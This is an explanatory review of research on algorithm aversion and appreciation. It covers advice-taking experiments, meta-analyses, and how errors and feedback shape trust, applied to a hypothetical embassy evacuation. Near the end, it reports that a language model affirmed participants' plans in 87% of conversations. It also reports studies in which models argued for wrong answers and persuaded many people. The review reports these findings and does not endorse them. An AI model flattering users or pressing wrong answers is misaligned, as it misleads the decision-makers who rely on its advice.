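# Algorithm aversion in high-stakes advice, and how AI advisors should respond to it

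## What algorithm aversion is and how advice-taking is measured

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, or less weight than the same advice would get from a person. In this literature, an algorithm is any computational procedure that turns inputs into a forecast, a probability, a summary or a recommendation, from a short statistical formula to a large language model. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s over whether clinicians or statistical formulas make better predictions, and over why people discount the formulas. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the phenomenon its current name in 2015, in an experimental study of how people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster.

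People also make the opposite mistake and follow a machine that is wrong. Both errors matter to governments because, as Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) point out in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, agencies and courts already use algorithms or are likely to. The research often involves an advisor, either a person or an AI system, that gives a judgement or recommendation, and a decision-maker who hears the advice, makes the choice and is accountable for it.

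### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence on advice-taking comes from one experimental design, the judge-advisor system, which researchers usually credit to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. The "judge" is simply the decision-maker. The procedure has three steps:

1. The decision-maker makes a first estimate alone.
2. The decision-maker sees the advisor's estimate of the same quantity.
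3. The decision-maker gives a final estimate, which may or may not differ from the first.

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a typical version. Thirty students in Israel estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. Before giving a final answer, they saw each question again with their first answer and that of an "advisor", which a computer had drawn at random from the answers of fifty earlier participants. A student who had guessed 1905 might see that advisor K had said 1830. The students weren't told the correct dates during the experiment. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

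The usual measure of what they did with it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official puts the chance of a coup in a neighbouring country at 20%. An advisor says 60%, and the official settles on 30%. The official has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the advisor's estimate, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the official ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the official adopted it fully.

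The measure has known weaknesses. When people move away from advice, researchers typically record a zero, which pushes the average up. The average can also obscure large differences in how people use advice. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) cites four experiments in which people chose either their own estimate or the advisor's about half the time, averaged the two in about a fifth of cases, and settled on another value between them in the rest. A mean weight of 0.3 may therefore describe a group in which hardly anyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice.

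### How much weight advice deserves

A weight of 0.25 is too low only if the advice deserved more. Bednarik and Schultze work out the benchmark for a simple case, in which both people's estimates scatter around the truth without leaning to either side, and the errors of one are independent of the errors of the other. Call the decision-maker's error variance (the average squared error) V_D and the advisor's V_A. If the decision-maker puts weight w on the advice and 1 − w on the first estimate, the error variance of the final estimate is

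(1 − w)² V_D + w² V_A

and the weight that makes this smallest is

w = V_D / (V_D + V_A).

If the decision-maker and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the advisor's error variance is a third of the decision-maker's, the best weight is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The official in the coup example should therefore have ended at 40% with the equally accurate advisor and at 50% with the more accurate one. The formula never gives a weight of exactly 0 or 1 as long as both make some errors, so even a much less accurate decision-maker should give their own first estimate a little weight. With error variances of 3 and 1, the best mixture has a variance of 0.75, which is lower than the advisor's variance of 1.

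In practice, decision-makers don't know the two variances, so Bednarik and Schultze ask what happens when people misjudge their own skill. If a decision-maker overrates their own accuracy threefold relative to the advisor's, an advisor who is in fact three times as accurate looks like an equal and gets a weight of 0.5. The final variance is then 1 instead of 0.75, which is a fairly mild penalty. They conclude more broadly that weighting by perceived skill works well if the perception is roughly right, while plain averaging is safer when differences in skill are small or hard to see.

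The assumptions limit where the benchmark applies. If the official and the advisor have both relied on the same faulty intelligence report, their errors overlap, and combining the two estimates does not remove the shared error. The benchmark is also hard to apply to a forecast of a single coup, because an observer can learn very little from one outcome about whether 30% or 50% was the better number. Estimating error variances requires many similar forecasts.

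### People discount human advice too

Yaniv's students had advisors from the same population with about the same knowledge, so equal weighting, a weight of 0.5, would have been sensible. The students' mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Yaniv estimated from the true dates that the best average weight was 0.44. Researchers call this pattern egocentric discounting, in which people give their own opinion more weight than an equally good opinion from someone else.

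The students had some sense of what they didn't know, since the less knowledgeable half gave the advice a weight of 0.33 and the more knowledgeable half 0.20. In a second experiment, the more knowledgeable participants also gave less weight to advice further from their own answer, down from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice. This is a problem for any advisor whose value lies in seeing something the decision-maker has missed, because that advice will often be far from the decision-maker's first estimate.

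Later work supports the general finding, though with a somewhat higher average. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that people moved 39% of the way towards the advice on average. What they had heard about the advisor made the clearest difference. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Once the analysis accounted for the description, the advice's actual accuracy had no separate effect. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies finding smaller moves had gone unpublished, so the true average may be below 39%.

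Yaniv's explanation is that people can inspect their own reasons but not the advisor's. A decision-maker may remember three facts that support their first estimate but see only a number from the advisor. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* questions whether the result is a mistake. It grants that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but adds that they also have to live outside the laboratory, where too much trust can end very badly. On that view, caution towards a stranger's number is a reasonable habit, even though it costs participants money when the advisors are honest.

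Underweighting advice does more harm when the advisor is much more accurate than the decision-maker. If the two are equally accurate, a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 still removes about 39% of the decision-maker's error variance, out of a possible 50%. This fits Yaniv's results, in which hearing the advice cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45, and giving it more weight would have reduced the error only slightly further. If the advisor has a third of the decision-maker's error variance, a weight of 0.27 leaves 56% of the original variance, while the best weight would leave 25%.

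A low weight on an algorithm's advice therefore does not by itself prove algorithm aversion. An official who moves a quarter of the way towards an AI system's forecast may move just as far towards a deputy's.

### Two definitions of aversion

Researchers have used "algorithm aversion" for two findings. In one, people give an algorithm less weight than its accuracy deserves, or pass it over for a less accurate human. In the other, people discount advice from a computer more than identical advice from a person. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected more than twenty definitions from the literature and found both meanings among them.

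Filiz and colleagues themselves use a strict version of the first definition, which counts as aversion only cases where people know that the algorithm is better and still decline to use it. In their experiment, participants chose between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and a human expert with a 60% chance, and they earned extra money for a success. Under this definition, every choice of the human expert counted as aversion.

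The second definition requires a different experiment, in which researchers show all participants the same advice, tell half that it came from a person and half that it came from an algorithm, and compare how much weight the two groups give it. This comparison does not take the quality of the advice into account.

The two definitions can classify the same person differently. Suppose a piece of advice deserves a weight of 0.75, and a decision-maker gives it 0.5 when it comes from an algorithm and 0.3 when it comes from a colleague. By the first definition the decision-maker is averse, because 0.5 is too little. By the second, they prefer the algorithm. This preference is called algorithm appreciation, a term Logg, Minson and Moore introduced in 2019. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines it as following identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm. A study that reports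 appreciation therefore doesn't show whether people use algorithms too little, enough or too much.

Aversion isn't necessarily an error, either. Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish cases by what is known about performance. Avoiding an algorithm looks like a serious mistake if it is better than people at the task, but looks right if people are better. Often nobody knows which is better, so the reluctance might or might not be a mistake. This is probably true of much advice on foreign policy.

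### Four outcomes of advice

People can move an estimate partway toward the advice, but many decisions have no middle option. An embassy, for example, either evacuates its staff or keeps them in place. When an advisor recommends one of two options, and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Decision-maker follows the advice | Decision-maker rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
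| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion is one cause) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (automation bias is one cause) | Appropriate reliance |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a watch officer might ignore reports of troop movements because the monitoring system gave no alert. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

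Counting outcomes in this way can still mislead. If the ambassador had already decided to evacuate and the AI system then recommends evacuation, we can't tell from their agreement whether the system had any influence. Most recent studies therefore record a first decision before showing the advice, as the judge-advisor experiment does, and look closely at the cases where the two disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes in these cases. A person who was wrong at first can switch to the correct advice or keep their answer, and a person who was right at first can keep their answer or switch to the wrong advice.

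This gives two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of the first kind of case in which the person switches, and relative self-reliance is the share of the second kind in which the person does not. Someone who accepts everything the machine recommends scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) does not count such blanket acceptance as appropriate reliance, even when the machine is accurate enough for the results to be good, because the person is merely complying.

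An official who follows every recommendation may still be acting reasonably. Suppose an AI system is right in 80% of cases and the official in 60%, and the official cannot tell the good recommendations from the bad. Following all of them is then the best available policy, even though it means over-relying on the system in the 20% of cases where it is wrong. Appropriate reliance requires some way of spotting errors, and a decision-maker without one can achieve it only by luck. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how some researchers avoid this problem by checking whether the person and the AI system together do better than the person alone.

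Asking people how much they trust a system cannot replace any of these measures, because it records an attitude rather than how much they actually rely on the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not reveal whether people follow the right advice. Of those experiments, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, so the review offers little evidence about professionals.

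### What marks high-stakes advice

Advice in diplomacy, crisis management and policy differs from dating the Suez Canal in ways that affect every measure above. Cases are rare, and no foreign ministry has seen enough coups of the same kind to estimate its own error variance, let alone an AI system's. Feedback comes late or never, since a ministry that follows advice to make a concession does not find out what would have happened if it had refused.

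The goals are often in dispute as well. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. The same can be true when a government must weigh its soldiers' safety against an ally's survival. The four outcomes assume that someone can eventually judge whether the advice was right. When officials disagree about what they want, someone can still check the forecasts in the advice, such as whether the ally will hold out until spring, but can't always judge whether the recommendation was right.

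Finally, decision-makers answer personally for what they choose. Yaniv's students typed their answers in private, without justifying them to anyone. Yaniv notes that the experiments largely lacked the usual reasons for sticking to an earlier position, such as saving face, not wanting to admit a mistake, or having to defend a decision to others. A minister who has announced a position in parliament has all of these reasons. Accountability can also make advice more attractive, because consulting someone spreads responsibility for the result, but it is far from clear that an official can share blame with software.

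## When people discount machine advice and when they prefer it

Experiments have found both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, sometimes on very similar tasks. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare the machine with different alternatives. Someone may prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's guess and still prefer a doctor's advice to the algorithm's. The type of task and the decision-maker's own expertise also affect which advice people prefer.

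### Experiments that found appreciation

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports a series of judge-advisor experiments that compared identical advice labeled as coming from either a human or an algorithm. Both labels were true in the first three experiments, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers and averaging is a simple algorithm.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice with a human label | Weight on advice with an algorithm label |
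|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict a song's place in the Billboard chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the weight again, with a single person as the human advisor | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the last of these experiments, another 52 participants chose which advisor to hear, and 39 of them picked the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also described the dating task to 119 researchers who study judgement and asked them to predict the weights. On average, the researchers wrongly expected the human advice to get 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's.

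Participants still made too little use of the algorithm. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm averaged the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The most accurate weights would have been about 0.5 for the one person and nearly 1 for the average, as long as the 314 estimates didn't share a bias. Participants therefore underweighted the person's advice by about 0.26 and the algorithm's by about 0.66. Relying more on the algorithm than on the person counts as algorithm appreciation, but these weights show severe aversion when compared with the most accurate ones.

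The preference also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Each participant first chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. 88% chose a statistical model over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. That is still a clear majority, but participants chose before seeing any data about the state or making an estimate, so they had no opinion to give up, unlike an official who has followed a country for years.

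The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey are more consistent with this pattern than their reputation suggests. Participants turned against a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, but those who hadn't seen its record either preferred the model or were indifferent.

### What the 2025 meta-analyses found

Two large reviews from 2025 pooled the experiments. Both report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. In these reviews, a positive d means that people favoured the AI over the human, and a negative d means the reverse. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of −0.5 means that a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time, compared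 with 50% if people had no preference.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personalization, meaning attention to the particular person or case. The average results fit this prediction, with d = 0.27 where both conditions held and d = −0.50 elsewhere. MIT's Sloan business school gives forecasting sales and guessing a painting's period as examples of tasks where people tend to prefer AI.

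In a supplement to the review, Qin and colleagues tested rival explanations. They had 13 coders rate 93 types of decision for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each involves. Neither rating reliably predicted appreciation, whether they combined the two or paired one with capability or personalization. Capability alone was not enough for appreciation. With eight outliers removed, d was −0.43 for tasks on which AI seemed capable but personalization seemed necessary, although this is based on only 27 effect sizes.

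The theory leaves a lot unexplained. Even under the conditions that favour AI, and with the same outliers removed, the 80% prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies should still find aversion. Appreciation was also stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, and stronger when each participant saw only one source than when participants compared both. Capability and personalization do not explain why a study's design should matter. The pattern is also a correlation across studies. Outside coders rated the tasks, and a study of sales forecasts differs from a study of medical advice in many other ways.

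Zehnle and colleagues (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, reviewed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people. They found a mild aversion to AI on average (d = −0.21) and argued that it is often a product of how researchers study the question. Their full results support this most clearly for the choice of human advisor to compare with AI. When the human was an expert, d was −0.27. When the human was not an expert, d was 0.01, which is effectively no preference. About 80% of the effect sizes came from comparisons with an expert. This difference explains much of the conflict with Logg and colleagues, whose human advisors were mostly ordinary participants.

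Aversion was also stronger when the same people judged both sources (−0.38) than when each person judged only one (−0.19). Real incentives, behavioural measures and field settings made smaller differences, each of which could easily be due to chance. The average d was −0.16 with a real incentive and −0.22 without one, −0.14 for behaviour and −0.23 for other responses, and −0.25 in field settings and −0.21 elsewhere.

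The conditions that increase aversion are normal in a foreign ministry. A minister who receives an AI system's forecast of a coup usually also has one from an ambassador, who is an expert, and compares the two side by side. Even if these conditions make consumers seem more averse to AI than they are, they may match a minister's situation quite well.

### Subjective tasks and special cases

An example makes the drivers of aversion easier to compare. Suppose rebels are approaching a capital, and a foreign minister must decide whether to evacuate the embassy. An AI system estimates a 70% chance that the city will fall within a month and recommends leaving.

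Two sets of results do not clearly show that people resist algorithms more on subjective tasks than on objective ones, though researchers have often suggested this. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), for example, describe consumers as generally hesitant to use algorithms when a task seems subjective. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, however, the algorithm label increased people's reliance on advice about as much for predicting romantic attraction (d = 0.44) as for guessing a person's weight (d = 0.42), which has a correct answer. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly more aversion on subjective tasks (−0.26 against −0.19), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

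Personalization may be the more useful idea. People might accept a machine's prediction about attraction between two strangers because they don't think of the strangers as special, yet object when the prediction is about themselves. If so, the minister's reaction will depend on how the minister sees the crisis. Whether a city will fall is a factual question, and a minister who thinks the system has learned from many similar sieges may welcome its forecast. One who sees this government and this rebel army as a unique case will be more sceptical. The recommendation to leave also depends on how much risk to staff the minister will accept to avoid abandoning an ally. A general-purpose system may seem badly placed to judge that, which suggests the minister will be averse to the recommendation.

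### Uncertainty that no forecaster can remove

Some outcomes are so hard to predict that even the best possible algorithm will often be wrong. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*) found that people are less willing to use the best possible algorithm when the outcome is less predictable. They attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error: each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between being off by zero days and by five feels much larger than the difference between being off by 50 days and by 55.

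A small example shows how this can lead people to choose the worse forecaster. Suppose an algorithm predicts how long a city will hold out and is always wrong by 5 days. A human forecaster is wrong by 1 day half the time and by 11 days the other half, so the human's average error is 6 days. The algorithm is better on average. But suppose that the felt cost of an error grows with its square root:

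- algorithm: √5 ≈ 2.24
- human: (√1 + √11) / 2 ≈ 2.16

The human's errors now feel less bad on average, because the chance of an almost perfect forecast makes up for the larger misses. The square root is only an illustration, but Dietvorst and Bharti did find that people choose between methods by how likely each seems to give a near-perfect answer. They also found that people prefer the method with more variable results when everything else is equal. Choosing this way does little harm in a predictable domain, where a good algorithm is often nearly perfect, but more in an unpredictable one, where it almost never is.

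A related mistake is to compare the algorithm with a goal instead of with the alternative. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes a study in which participants stuck with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better. They had learned that the algorithm usually missed their performance target, but the human forecasts would have missed it more often.

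Wars and coups are hard to predict, so this driver points strongly towards aversion in the embassy case. The minister may reject a system that is right somewhat more often than the ambassador because neither is right often enough, and then rely on the ambassador anyway. It can be rational, though, to choose the forecaster with the best chance of being almost exactly right, because the size of an error sometimes stops mattering beyond a certain point. If the last flight leaves on Friday, a warning that comes three days late may be as useless as one that comes three weeks late.

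### Grave consequences

Filiz and colleagues found that people were less likely to use the better tool when a lot was at stake, although one might expect them to choose more carefully. In their experiment, each of 143 German students chose either a human expert or an algorithm to perform one of six services. The algorithm's chance of success was 10 percentage points higher. Three of the services could have grave consequences: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

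In the grave scenarios, 49% of the students chose the human expert, compared with 29% in the others. The students earned €4 for a success in every scenario, so choosing the human always cost them an expected 40 cents. Each additional point of perceived gravity, on a scale from 0 to 10, lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by about 3.9 percentage points. Filiz and colleagues call this the tragedy of algorithm aversion, because people give up the better chance of success where failure would do the most harm.

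The result is suggestive, but the experiment was small, with only 22 to 25 students seeing each scenario. The scenarios also differed in more than gravity. For example, the students were used to computer weather forecasts, and 76% chose the algorithm in that scenario. They rated the gravity of choosing recipes at 7.9 out of 10, not far below criminal cases at 8.7, so they did not see all the supposedly trivial scenarios as trivial. The consequences were imaginary, and the students were asked who should perform a service, not how much weight to give advice.

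Other evidence is mixed. Filiz and colleagues cite one earlier study that found an effect of consequences and another that found none. In Zehnle and colleagues' review, aversion was somewhat stronger for high-stakes tasks (−0.28) than for low-stakes ones (−0.17), but the gap might be due to chance. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts had 384 people make investment decisions in a judge-advisor experiment. Participants gave more weight to advice labeled as human than to advice labeled as AI, but raising the stakes did not change the weight they gave to AI advice.

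Having to act on the advice may matter more than the stakes. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. The decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less so when the matter felt distant or had little personal relevance. The bystanders had no clear preference. An analyst who reviews the embassy forecast in a training exercise might therefore rate it highly, while the minister who has to order the evacuation sets it aside. The gravity of the decision probably increases aversion in this case, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the effect of uncertainty.

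### The decision-maker's expertise

Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 online workers. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph. They also estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The advice on these forecasts came from a public forecasting tournament.

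The online workers gave more weight to advice with an algorithm label, as in the earlier experiments. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whatever its label, and less than the roughly 30% that is usual in such research. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate with human advice, but the online workers' forecasts were more accurate with algorithmic advice.

The accuracy result rests on only three events, so it is weak evidence that experts lose accuracy by stubbornly discounting advice. The advice was very good on Tesla but poor on the cyber sanctions, where it gave a 12% chance to something that then happened. The groups also differed in more than expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, while the online workers were about evenly split between men and women. Experts should also give advice less weight than beginners do, because experts' own estimates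 are usually better, but three questions are too few to show how much less.

The professionals ignored the human forecasters as well, so their behaviour is not algorithm aversion in the sense of preferring a human advisor. The same effect may occur in medicine. Filiz and colleagues cite research comparing experienced radiologists with emergency physicians, which suggests that resistance to algorithmic advice on chest X-rays may grow with experience.

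In the embassy case, experts may rely too little on any outside view. A minister new to the region may be fairly open to the system's forecast, but the ambassador and the desk officers who brief the minister may discount it heavily. They might discount the same forecast from an outside academic just as heavily, so if they ignore the system, that does not show they did so because it is a machine.

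### Control and blame

People may also resist algorithms because they want to keep control of a decision. Zehnle and colleagues found a d of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for AI with limited autonomy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, likewise found that even slight control over an algorithm's forecast makes people more willing to use it. An advisor leaves the final choice to the decision-maker, so the wish for control should cause less aversion to advice than to full automation. That aversion might return if the minister felt that overruling the system would look bad in a later inquiry, since the minister would then have less freedom in practice.

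Decision-makers might favour a machine because they can blame it for an unpopular choice. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested this with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. Participants imagined being a senior manager predicting the performance of ten software engineers. Some participants' predictions would decide who got a promotion, and others' would decide who lost their job. Some participants could also test an algorithm before choosing whether to delegate the decision to it.

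Participants tended to hand over dismissals to the algorithm more readily than promotions. But the effect depended heavily on whether they could test it first, and on how much they trusted human and machine forecasts in general. Overall, Maasland and Weißmüller found that aversion to the algorithm outweighed the wish to avoid blame. Nobody in the experiment faced an angry employee or a lawsuit, so the wish to avoid blame may be stronger in real life.

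Using an algorithm can also attract blame. Dietvorst and Bartels cite a 2013 study in which people preferred doctors who did not consult algorithms before a medical decision. If the evacuation proves unnecessary, the minister may be blamed less for having followed the system's recommendation, but if the minister leaves staff in place on a machine's advice and some of them die, citing that advice could increase the blame. The minister might therefore be more receptive to a cautious recommendation from the system than to a risky one, although none of these experiments tested that.

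### From consumers to ministries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who do not make such decisions for a living. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, only 5% of the 440 effect sizes came from field settings, 88% came from studies without real incentives, and 4 came from public-sector research. A typical participant read a short description of an imaginary choice and had no colleagues to consult, no record to defend and no later contact with the algorithm.

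We can therefore infer very little about a foreign ministry from the average sizes of these effects. Even among the pooled studies, Zehnle and colleagues' prediction interval ran from −1.20 to 0.78, which covers everything from a very strong preference for the human to a strong preference for the AI. The explanations transfer better than the averages, because officials also hold prior opinions, compare machines with experts and dislike forecasts that are rarely exactly right, and they probably do so more than consumers. The most direct evidence comes from Logg and colleagues' security professionals, who discounted the advice. Researchers have also begun to test military samples, such as the 236 West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

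### Whether people are still averse to language models

Much of the older evidence concerns statistical formulas or systems that participants never used. Zehnle and colleagues found stronger aversion in studies from 2015 to 2019 (d = −0.42) than in studies from 2020 onwards (d = −0.12). In the later studies, judgements of competence showed no aversion (0.02), but behaviour still did (−0.19). These figures mostly predate everyday use of language models, as the newest articles in the review are from 2023. The newest in Qin and colleagues' review are from 2022.

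Newer experiments let people talk to a model. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest didn't discuss it. Participants were told which kind of advisor they had, but about a third of those with a human advisor suspected it was a machine.

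Participants rated the language model as far more trustworthy than the human advisor (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). But average donations did not differ significantly (£25.80 with the model, £28.30 with a human and £30.40 with no advisor). One likely reason is that both kinds of advisor recommended about £36 when they recommended an amount. The experiment therefore doesn't show how participants would have acted if the model and the human had disagreed.

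The high ratings may also reflect the advice more than its source. The model wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisors, and gave far more facts and reasons. It was also more agreeable, affirming the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the advice identical, whereas Maier and colleagues compared the two kinds of advisor as people would encounter them in practice.

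*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants judged language models more persuasive, likeable and reliable than human advisors. In one of its experiments, 94% of those who interacted with a model correctly identified it as an AI, so the good ratings did not depend on mistaking it for a person.

These results make a general aversion to language models look unlikely, at least in what people say about them. They do not show what a minister would do in the harder case, when a language model disagrees with a trusted ambassador. The human advisors in Maier and colleagues' experiment were other participants with no special knowledge, and Zehnle and colleagues had already found no aversion when the human alternative was a non-expert.

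## How errors and missing feedback change trust in an advisor

Most of the experiments so far measured how people treat an advisor they have just met. An official who works with an AI system for years will see some of its advice fail and will never learn whether much of the rest was right. Both experiences affect how much weight the official gives the next piece of advice.

### How far one failure should lower trust

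Even a good advisor is sometimes wrong, so it is reasonable to lose some trust after an error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much. Suppose an official is 75% sure that an AI system is good, meaning that it is right 80% of the time. The official thinks there is a 25% chance that it does no better than a coin flip. The system then gets a yes-or-no forecast wrong. A good system would do this 20% of the time and a coin-flipper 50% of the time, so

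P(good | one miss) = (0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.275 ≈ 0.55.

The official should now be about 55% sure that the system is good. That is a large drop for a single mistake, but the chance that the system's next forecast is right falls only from 72.5% to about 66%, so an official who is right in 60% of such cases should still follow it. After a second miss in a row, the belief should be about 32% and the expected accuracy just under 60%, so the official no longer has a reason to prefer the system.

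A correct forecast would have raised the belief from 75% to 83%, so it takes about two successes to make up for one miss. A good system averages four successes per miss, so it will earn trust over time if the official keeps watching. An official who gives up after the first miss won't see the later successes that would restore trust.

In this example, only a fall below 55% would be aversion, but the right figure depends on what else the official thinks the system might be. If the worry is a software fault that makes the system wrong 90% of the time, the same miss should lower the belief to 40%. The right figure also depends on how confident the official was before the miss. An official who is 95% sure that a long-serving ambassador is good should still be 88% sure after one miss. Forgiving the ambassador more readily than the machine can therefore be rational if the ambassador has earned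 that confidence.

### Seeing an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 participants to test how people react to a machine's errors. In three of them, participants played an admissions officer and predicted from applications how well real business-school students had done. In the other two, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, a task that Logg and colleagues later used. The researchers built a statistical model for each task.

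In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to see the model's forecasts, a human's forecasts (usually their own), both, or neither. Those who saw forecasts went through 15 students or 10 states and saw the true answers alongside the forecasts. Everyone then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus. The remaining experiment showed everyone both sets of forecasts.

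The model forecast more accurately than the humans in all five experiments. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who saw both forecasters, although 83% of them had seen the model beat the human. Seeing the human's larger errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

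The choice cost participants money. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. In the larger airline experiment, the figures were 49 cents and 30 cents.

The effect varied a lot in size. The published test statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model in the first student experiment, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments. A bigger lead for the model may therefore reduce the effect, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

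Participants may not have lost too much faith in the model's accuracy. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked 6 perfectly. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15, which was still too many. They also still expected the model's average error to be smaller than their own (5.8 places against 7.3).

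Participants erred more in how they acted on these beliefs than in the beliefs themselves. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human.

One possible reason is that participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes. If that were true, a human's past errors would be a poorer guide to their next forecast. But participants showed little sign of learning in the experiment where everyone saw both forecasters. Their average error was 29.1 percentiles in the practice round and 28.6 in the paid round.

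### Language models with good and bad records

A statistical model gives only a number, while a language model can argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues studied how this affects trust over repeated conversations. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth discussion tested whether the participant would adopt the advisor's answer given that record.

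In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned either to learn the correct answer after each discussion or not to. The final question was one the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a static hint, one line that named an answer without giving reasons.

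| Share who adopted the wrong final answer | Advisor right four times before | Advisor wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, participants trusted the model with a good record much more than the one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference, and the model that had always been wrong still persuaded 48%. The pattern was the same with static hints, but at a lower level. Conversation made the advisor more persuasive, but there was no clear evidence that it helped participants judge its reliability.

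People were even easier to persuade when they were unsure. The first two experiments ended with a question that participants had little confidence in answering. Without feedback, 89% of participants switched to the answer given by the model that had always been wrong. Among those who had just seen it proved wrong four times in a row, 61% switched. About 40% might have switched by chance, since many were nearly guessing. Still, the official in the earlier example should be only 7% sure that a system is good after four straight errors.

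The 67% figure shows that a good record can also mislead, but participants had some reason to defer to that model. It had given four correct answers in a row, and across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

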